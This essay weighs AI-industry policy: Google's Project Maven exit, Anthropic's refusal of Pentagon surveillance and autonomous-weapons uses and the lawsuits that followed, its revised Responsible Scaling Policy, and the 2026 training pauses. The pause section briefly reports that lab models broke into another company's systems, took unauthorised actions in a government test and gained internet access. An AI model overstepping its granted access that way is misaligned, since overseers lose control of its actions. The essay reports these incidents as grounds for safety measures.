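The best-known objection to a pause came from Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supported care in disclosing discoveries but opposed slowing discovery itself. She argued that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI labs, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar ones. Anthropic and OpenAI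 cited her in their statement. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but no obvious interest in having people find weaknesses in encryption.

Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which is some evidence that she is right. But if she is, the influence a lab gains from such a finding won't last long, because once several labs and a few foreign governments know the same thing, officials have much less reason to consult the lab that told them first.

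Her argument also leaves open how far behind the others are. If a Chinese lab would find the same weaknesses within three months, an American pause would achieve almost nothing. If it would need three years on its own, but could get there sooner by stealing American work, a pause might preserve much of the time needed to replace the vulnerable encryption. The companies keep their methods and the exact timing of their discoveries secret, so outsiders can't estimate the gap. Even a long delay would not protect the encrypted messages that adversaries are already collecting to read once they can.

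It is too early to conclude much from this. Moonshot released its model less than two months before these events, and influence on a standard or a law usually takes years to show. The comparison with the American companies is also unfair to Moonshot, because the NSA would not have given a Chinese lab a say over American encryption however carefully it trained its models. A better test would be whether the NSA still consults an American lab a couple of years after that lab pauses its cryptography research when asked.

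## Google and Anthropic refuse military uses

In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. These cases can help show whether refusing military work affects a company's credibility and its access to the officials who write the military's rules. They can't show whether a lab loses expertise when it gives up research, because both companies refused only some military uses and continued their AI research.

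### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Maven's software was meant to pick out objects such as vehicles and people, so that analysts could concentrate on the footage that mattered. Google joined as a subcontractor and helped the military use Google's image recognition tools. The company told its staff that the software only flagged images for people to review. But the military also uses drone footage to find people to attack, and many employees thought Google would be helping with that.

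Gizmodo revealed Google's role in March 2018. By early April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen people resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not seek a new contract when this one ended in March 2019.

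Pichai published a set of AI principles a week later. They included four things that Google would not build:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance tools that violate internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights

This was less than the employees had asked for. Google said it would still work with the military on things like cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The principles may not even have ruled out Maven, since the main purpose of software that labels objects in a video isn't to injure people.

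Google's executives had told staff that Maven was worth $9 million, but leaked emails showed that the executives hoped it would grow to as much as $250 million a year. In October 2018 Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the required security certifications. Google probably gave up more than IBM did when IBM left facial recognition, but Google's staff had forced the decision on Maven, so it shows little about what the company's managers believed.

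### Google's seats and the Pentagon's ethics principles

In 2018 the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside technologists and academics, to draft ethics principles for military AI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the panel. He left the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, in June 2019 but remained a technical adviser to the company and a large shareholder. Milo Medin, a Google vice-president, was also a member of the panel.

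Both men had joined the Defense Innovation Board in 2016, before Maven existed, and were still members when the board approved the principles on 31 October 2019, seven months after Google's contract ended. They served as individuals, and another member, Michael McQuade of Carnegie Mellon University, led the work. Google itself doesn't seem to have had a formal part, although the board held public meetings and consulted more than 100 experts.

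The Pentagon adopted the principles in February 2020 with small changes. They require military AI to be:

- **responsible**, with people using appropriate judgement and answering for the results
- **equitable**, with steps to reduce unintended bias
- **traceable**, so that staff understand how a system works and can audit it
- **reliable**, with testing for clearly defined uses
- **governable**, so that people can switch off a system that misbehaves

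None of these rules out autonomous weapons, or the use of AI to find targets for drones.

So Google's people kept their seats despite its refusal, and they gained new ones. In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired. Andrew Moore, who led AI work in Google's cloud business, was also a commissioner.

It is much harder to show that the seats gave Google any influence, because nothing in the five principles clearly came from Google. The staff protest may have mattered more. The Pentagon asked for the principles soon after the protest, when it had an obvious reason to reassure engineers whose help it wanted. But it might have wanted such principles anyway, and no public testimony settles the question.

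Google lost some credibility in Washington. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, the most senior American military officer, told senators that Google's work in China was indirectly benefiting the Chinese military. Critics thought Google was hypocritical to do research in China while turning down work for the Pentagon.

### Maven continues and Google returns

Other companies carried on with Maven. Palantir, which makes data analysis software for governments, took over much of the work, and its Maven Smart System became one of the military's main tools for combining intelligence and choosing targets. By 2025 the Pentagon had raised the limit on the system's contract to about $1.3 billion. Google's rivals did not copy its pledge. In October 2018 Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon said their companies would keep working with the military.

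Google also soon returned to military work. In December 2022 it became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it removed from its AI principles the list of things it would not build, which included the pledge on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on it. In the new version, Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

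That July, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting" (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Google's Gemini was on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for its staff, before its rivals' models. ChatGPT and Grok were added in August 2026, according to Vincent (2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By June 2026 the Pentagon was also testing Google's models for its classified systems (Tech Times, 2026, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*).

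Google's pledge lasted less than seven years, about as long as Axon's restraint on face matching. In that time it didn't change any law or any rival's terms. At most, it helped prompt a set of principles that permit what the protesters objected to. But the refusal did little lasting damage to Google's access, which suggests that a company with products the Pentagon wants can turn down one job and regain its standing within a few years.

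### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic had gone further into military work than Google had in 2018. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a special version, Claude Gov. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these details among the undisputed facts.

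Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for the public. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or see how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for each:

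- **Surveillance.** AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible, and existing law was not written with them in mind. Claude might also collect more information about Americans than its user intended.
- **Autonomous weapons.** Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how serious a mistake could be.

Better models could remove the second objection, which is about the current technology, but the first would remain unless the law changed.

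On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other vendors had never raised them, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

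### What the government did in return

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it, even on unrelated work. Several agencies cut off Claude within hours. Anthropic told the court that these measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they took effect.

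Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. They reached opposite conclusions:

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law Hegseth used | A procurement law on the risk that an adversary may sabotage sensitive military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Blocked the government's measures in late March | Declined to suspend the designation on 8 April |
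| Main ruling | 27 August: the government acted illegally | 25 September: the Pentagon acted legally, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Why the court thought the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Struck down the first designation, the order to all agencies and the ban on contractors' unrelated business | Left the second designation in force, so the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its supply chain |

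Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, relied heavily on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on military AI for years, during which the Pentagon gave it a contract and tried to expand the relationship. The Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed (Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not address free speech because she thought the law gave Hegseth no authority to exclude Anthropic.

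In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin pointed to evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had considered declaring it essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Michael had written the memo that justified the designation, and in it he complained, among other things, that Anthropic had become more hostile "through the press".

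Both judges may be partly right. Anthropic's refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, which Lin agreed it was free to do. But the refusal doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. If Lin is right, another company that refused the same terms quietly might have lost only its contract.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the decision threatened every defence contractor (Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The court had not decided by 20 November. That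 day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

So at the start of December 2026 Anthropic was still shut out of Pentagon contracts, while other federal agencies were free to use Claude.

### Should a vendor set limits on the military?

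The government argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights, and that a company selling software should not have a veto. Microsoft's Brad Smith made a related point in 2018, when he wanted elected governments to regulate companies rather than the reverse.

The Pentagon also had practical worries. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December 2025 meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it. Katsas took seriously the possibility that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and make an operation fail (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

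Amodei replied that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He said the limits came from what Anthropic knew about how its models behave and fail. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. To address the fear of a shutdown, Anthropic gave the San Francisco court evidence that it can't alter or switch off a model once the military has installed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. A model might still refuse a request because of its training, but the Pentagon tests each model before using it.

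The government is right that no company should be approving operations while they are under way. But a limit agreed in advance is different, because a customer who dislikes it can buy from someone else. The Pentagon's argument was strongest when it had no other supplier. Michael has since called it a mistake that the Pentagon was "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The argument would become strong again if every leading company insisted on the same limits, since the companies would then in effect be setting military policy.

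The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides were arguing mainly about who decides how Claude is used, and Anthropic's refusal may not have prevented any such use so far.

### Rivals' terms and the law

Anthropic's rivals quickly took its place. xAI had accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work in the week of Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI announced its own deal hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but said its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. It also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety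 software. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called these protections "safety theater".

Within days, after heavy criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause to their contract against intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. This is the change that Anthropic's refusal is most likely to have caused, because without the refusal few people would have read OpenAI's contract so closely or had another company's terms to compare it with. The word "intentionally" weakens the clause, since Amodei was partly worried that a model would collect more than its user meant it to. OpenAI's limit on weapons mostly follows existing rules, so it could loosen if the Pentagon changed its policy.

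The Pentagon changed its own rules in the opposite direction. Hegseth issued his order on lawful use while he was negotiating with Anthropic, and Anthropic's refusal did not persuade him to change it. Congress doesn't appear to have written either of Anthropic's limits into law. The lawsuit could even leave the law worse from Anthropic's point of view, because if the appeals court's ruling stands, officials will have a precedent for excluding the next company that refuses a contract term they consider essential.

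### What the refusal cost Anthropic

By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Claude and expected to finish by the end of the month. Work on Palantir's Maven system, the successor to the project that Google had left, moved first. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both, though he had a strong interest in saying so.

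As a result, Anthropic probably lost influence as well as sales. Biddle found, in documents that The Intercept obtained by suing the government, that the Pentagon expected its AI suppliers to help shape how the military uses their technology. OpenAI, Google and xAI can still do that as suppliers if they want to, but Anthropic can't. The warning about losing influence looks right here, although Anthropic lost its place by refusing two uses, without giving up any research.

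Anthropic's credibility seems to have risen with other audiences. Supporters who filed briefs for it included former heads of the armed services, 149 former judges, technology trade groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Many of them were probably more worried about the government's power over companies than about autonomous weapons. But the refusal was also a costly signal, unlike IBM's exit, because Hegseth had told Anthropic what he would do if it refused. The government pointed out in court that Anthropic's valuation had since gone up, so the refusal may have helped it commercially, but Anthropic could hardly have counted on that in February.

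Anthropic also kept its access to the rest of the government. In April Amodei went to the White House for talks about Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, and the company called the talks productive. News reports indicated that NASA and the NSA had started using the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and by December it was consulting Anthropic about weaknesses in encryption. Officials needed to know what Anthropic's models could do, whatever they thought of its contract terms. A company with less capable models might not have got those meetings after a public fight with the president.

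## Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier, and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic lost its place as a Pentagon supplier by refusing two uses of its models, but it never stopped building models. It has argued since 2023 that falling behind would be a far greater loss, because a lab without frontier models can't do the most useful safety research and has less power to improve other companies' practices. The argument suits Anthropic commercially, which is a reason to check it carefully but not to dismiss it. Its claims need separate tests, because some depend on a lab leading the field and others only on it keeping up.

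### Access to powerful models

The earliest full statement is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), from March of that year. Anthropic gave four reasons why safety researchers need to work with the largest models:

- Many of the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles.
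- Researchers need to see how the methods and the dangers change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will need strong evidence of it, and that evidence will probably have to come from large models.

Anthropic also said that if the safety problem proved unsolvable, it would collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI.

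This is the premise about expertise again, and it is fairly convincing. But Anthropic's stated worry was that careful researchers would only ever work on systems "far behind the frontier", and a lab can be six months behind without being far behind. The researchers also need access to the models more than they need to build them. A lab that had stopped building models could still study its own last one, models that anyone can download, and the ones its rivals sell. It would miss unreleased models and the details of how rivals train them, unless a rival gave its staff access. That loss matters because the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened during companies' internal tests.

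Anthropic's chief executive has since weakened the case against a lab stopping now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too simple to teach researchers much about the risks. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By September 2026 he thought existing models were "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He was arguing for the whole industry to slow down, not for one lab to stop. But if he is right about the models, a lab that stopped building new ones would still have plenty of useful work for a year or two.

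Access has also produced less persuasive evidence than Anthropic hoped. In May 2025 the company turned on its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models were unlikely to help people make biological or chemical weapons. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

### The race to the top

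The race to the top is Anthropic's name for competition that pushes AI companies to match each other's safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, explained how it is supposed to work, mainly through recruiting:

1. Anthropic adopts some responsible practice.
2. A candidate with several job offers chooses Anthropic partly because of it.
3. Amodei asks the candidate to tell this to the companies they turned down.
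4. Once a few candidates have done so, the other companies become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei wrote that this happens "almost without fail", and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The claim is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, but he didn't name a practice or a company that changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, mostly liked the mechanism but objected that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of, so rivals may overestimate how much the practice matters to candidates.

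An exit would probably break this mechanism, because a lab that no longer builds frontier models has little to offer the people everyone else wants to hire. Falling into second place probably wouldn't break it. Amodei granted in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though not "quite as powerfully". He also admitted that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence to lead on safety, and that this makes others race too. He argued that it could set a good example from second place instead.

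### How a company policy reached the statute book

The best evidence for the race to the top is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy required a matching set of safeguards for each level of dangerous ability a model reached, and Anthropic promised to pause training and deployment if they weren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, had worked out the basic idea that year with METR, a group that tests AI models but doesn't build them.

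In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks. They write that these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic (2026) claims only that the principles helped to inform such laws.

Anthropic was near the frontier in 2023 but not leading it. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. Amodei later said in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations that this delayed its release by roughly six months. By March 2023 the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, and Anthropic began to release it. Six days after *Core views* appeared, OpenAI released GPT-4, which most people regarded as the strongest public model for the rest of the year. Anthropic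 therefore produced its most influential norm while it was behind the leader. This supports Amodei's footnote, but it doesn't show what a lab could do after stopping, because Anthropic was still building models close to the frontier.

It is also unclear how much of the spread Anthropic caused. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind published its own eight months after. By then governments were pushing for frameworks too. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish such frameworks. Some of the 11 probably wrote theirs to keep that promise. The governments might not have asked for this kind of document without Anthropic's example, but METR was also promoting the idea. Anthropic probably deserves a good deal of credit for the first few frameworks and less for the rest.

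The laws also adopted the least demanding part of the policy. They require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but don't require anyone to stop development. Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that no government had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards, or a pause under set conditions. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger added in the discussion below the post that the original plan had depended on turning such policies into regulation, and that this was "now extremely unlikely to happen".

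Karnofsky thinks that in the current political climate, regulators can much more easily require what AI developers already do than what nobody does yet. An example from another field is Washington State's facial recognition law, which included a rule on outside testing that Microsoft could already meet. If he is right, the public gains from having at least one careful developer whose practices officials can use as a basis for rules. But that developer doesn't have to be Anthropic, since officials could still use the practices of OpenAI or Google if Anthropic left.

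His observation is also a reason to pause. If governments require only what a developer has already tried, they won't require pauses until some developer has paused without serious harm to itself, rather than just recommending that the whole industry pause. Karnofsky might reply that policymakers care enormously about not slowing the industry down, so a pause that set a developer back badly would put them off. That depends on how much a pause sets a developer back, and when he wrote, in February 2026, no leading lab had tried one that would have let policymakers find out.

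### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

That month Anthropic removed the promise from its policy. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

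This is almost exactly the warning about lost influence, but the policy's next sentence begins "Although this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic thought the situation likely enough to prepare for. That is reasonable, but it means Anthropic gave up the promise because of a prediction, without an example of a careful lab that had paused and lost its influence.

The promise had been weaker than it looked because it allowed exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 version widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

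In 2026 Anthropic put two narrower promises to delay in an appendix. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could fit two years of AI progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, into one:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
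- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

The first promise may never apply, because Anthropic could lead the field for years without ever having a lead it considered significant. Amodei wrote in the November essay that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

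Karnofsky had better reasons for the change than the fear of falling behind. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold might have forced the company to stop, so staff felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think they gave in, but he didn't want anyone to have to assess risks under that pressure. The next set of safeguards would also have required protecting models from state-backed hackers, and he saw no way to do that in the time available, perhaps two years, without halting or nearly halting development. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to think it better than leaving in place a promise the company would not honour.

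None of this persuaded Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong. He replied to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He said nearly everyone he spoke to had dismissed his objection that no AI company could keep out state hackers. He considered the change a broken promise. Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have thought the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

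So Anthropic lost some credibility with safety researchers, a group whose good opinion it needs for recruiting, by making it easier to continue.

### Crying wolf, or a credible signal

Karnofsky also argued that a pause by Anthropic alone would backfire. He described a wide "grey zone" in which a lab can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot yet convince others that they are dangerous. He expected that a lab that paused in this zone would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire.

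Williams and Freund, by contrast, thought a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have spurred others to act. They doubted that anyone would react as strongly if Anthropic called the risk unacceptable in a report and released the model anyway.

The two views are about different things, and both could be right. A costly pause shows that a company believes what it says, but not that the belief is true. Karnofsky feared that people would think Anthropic was sincere but mistaken. Whether they would depends on what else they know. He was probably right about how people would have reacted to a pause in February, when the evidence on biological weapons was ambiguous. He added that a pause might become a good idea later, depending on the evidence and the politics, and said he had a private document on the circumstances that would justify one.

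His other argument was that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose that everyone stop. That seems right, since the proposal carries little weight when it comes from the losing side. But a lab could use this argument to justify never stopping, by saying that it must catch up when it is behind and must keep its lead when it is ahead to preserve its bargaining power. The argument would be easier to trust if Anthropic had said how large a lead it would need before making the offer, and to whom it would make it.

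Karnofsky also doubted that the companies were stuck in a race they all wanted to escape. He thought some of those just behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity. Five months later, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. It described each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They gave up very little by signing, but their signatures suggest that more of Anthropic's rivals wanted a way out than Karnofsky had assumed.

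### How long would a lab that stopped keep its seat?

An AI lab that stopped frontier development would most obviously risk its place in the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in 2023 to agree on good safety practices and share information about threats. Its board is made up of representatives from member companies. The forum doesn't lobby, so membership gives a lab contact with other labs more than influence over legislation.

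For membership, the Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Suppose that a lab releases the best model in the world on 1 January 2027 and then stops. On 1 April a rival releases a better one to the public. The lab's model still qualifies, because the rival's hasn't been out for a year. On 1 April 2028 the rival's model reaches 12 months, and the lab's model no longer qualifies, 15 months after the lab stopped.

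If a rival passes a lab *t* months after the lab stops, the lab's model fails the Forum's test *t* + 12 months after the stop. If the rival passed it four months before the stop, *t* is −4 and the model fails after eight months. The 12 months begin only when the rival's model is widely deployed, so a model given only to a few chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, presumably wouldn't count. These dates are approximate, because the Forum looks at a range of benchmarks and a model can fall behind on some before others.

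A lab that failed the test might still keep its seat. Under the criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to "develop or deploy at scale" frontier models. The criteria concern ability, so a lab that had recently stopped building such models could truthfully say it was still able to. They don't cover how a member loses its seat. Members must also have safety reviews that can lead to delaying or suspending a model's release, so a company would be unlikely to lose its seat for such a pause.

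A lab that left for good would probably have to give up its seat eventually, if only because the other members would no longer want to share secrets with it. It would then lose much of the regular contact with practitioners that Collins and Evans think interactional expertise depends on.

### What Anthropic's position has brought it

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was at or near the front of the field, so its influence with governments should have been close to its peak. On 4 June it wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It wanted an international mechanism for this, loosely modeled on arms-control treaties. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*).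 OpenAI had argued the day before Anthropic's statement that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules.

Eight days after Anthropic's call, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned to the market on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Being at the frontier exposed Anthropic to this action rather than protecting it, since a lab without such models would have had nothing to withdraw.

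The withdrawal also counts against Karnofsky's view of regulators, because no developer routinely took its best models off the market when officials asked. But an executive order from the same month supports his view. It set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government up to 30 days before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving government testers early access since 2024. Officials seem to build on existing practice when they write lasting rules, but not when something alarms them.

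Habryka had questioned the whole strategy in a 2023 comment, quoted in *Anthropic* (Matuschak, 2023). He thought Anthropic planned to do a lot of research that made AI more capable, so that it would have a say when AI became dangerous, and then to behave better than the others who had one. He didn't think this was certain to fail, but he thought it relied on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and that without that trust the company was just "another player" in an arms race. Events since then partly support his view. Anthropic did get a hearing, but its main domestic success was a set of disclosure laws, and by its own account it had helped AI advance faster.

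In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center objected that Anthropic warned against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and that the company had removed its promise to pause. According to the Center and The Next Web, more than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signers want AI to advance faster, so they can't all have had the same complaint. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, where a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them.

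Karpf's (2026) criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* went further, because it would apply even if Anthropic had all the influence it wants. Karpf accepted that Amodei is sincere, but argued that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they become inconvenient. He thought the government should write and enforce the rules, and that it is a mistake to let an industry shape its own regulation, however well its leaders mean. On this view, the public would lose little if a lab gave up its influence by stopping, and might even gain.

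The dropped promise is the kind of revision Karpf had in mind. His argument is weaker on where governments would get their knowledge. The diplomats who put export controls on "intrusion software" in 2013 wrote a rule that hindered the people who fix software, and they needed practitioners to correct it. Still, officials can ask a company for information without letting it choose the policy.

### The pauses of 2026

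Both leading American labs stopped some of their work during the second half of the year:

| When | Company | What stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training, for two weeks | Its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test |
| Summer, disclosed around 1 September | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test |
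| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited access to the internet |
| Autumn | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models, until its misuse filters improve | The filters were not good enough for more capable models |
| November to January at least | Anthropic | The main training run of its next model, for at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment first |

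Nolan (2026) describes the first two in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. OpenAI described its September pause in detail in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Amodei announced the paused releases, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

All five were pauses, and in none of them did a company give up AI research as a whole.

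On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay a training run by six weeks, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race as close as this one. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, disagreed. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reported that in the project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks, though Lifland thought this estimate slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so the training run can presumably start in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

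Lifland expected another of Amodei's announcements to have more effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Lifland's model predicts that if Anthropic kept this up while AI took over more of the research, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for everyone. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown.

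Moving staff may be a bigger sacrifice than the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. A delayed training run can still start in January, but those employees won't be there to improve the next model.

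#### Did the companies lose standing?

There is no sign that the pauses hurt the labs. Anthropic went public a few months after its summer pause, and its share price rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the November announcement. Two days later, American intelligence agencies said they had consulted AI companies about weaknesses in encryption. OpenAI, which had paused twice, and Anthropic, which was in the middle of its delay, both took part in those discussions.

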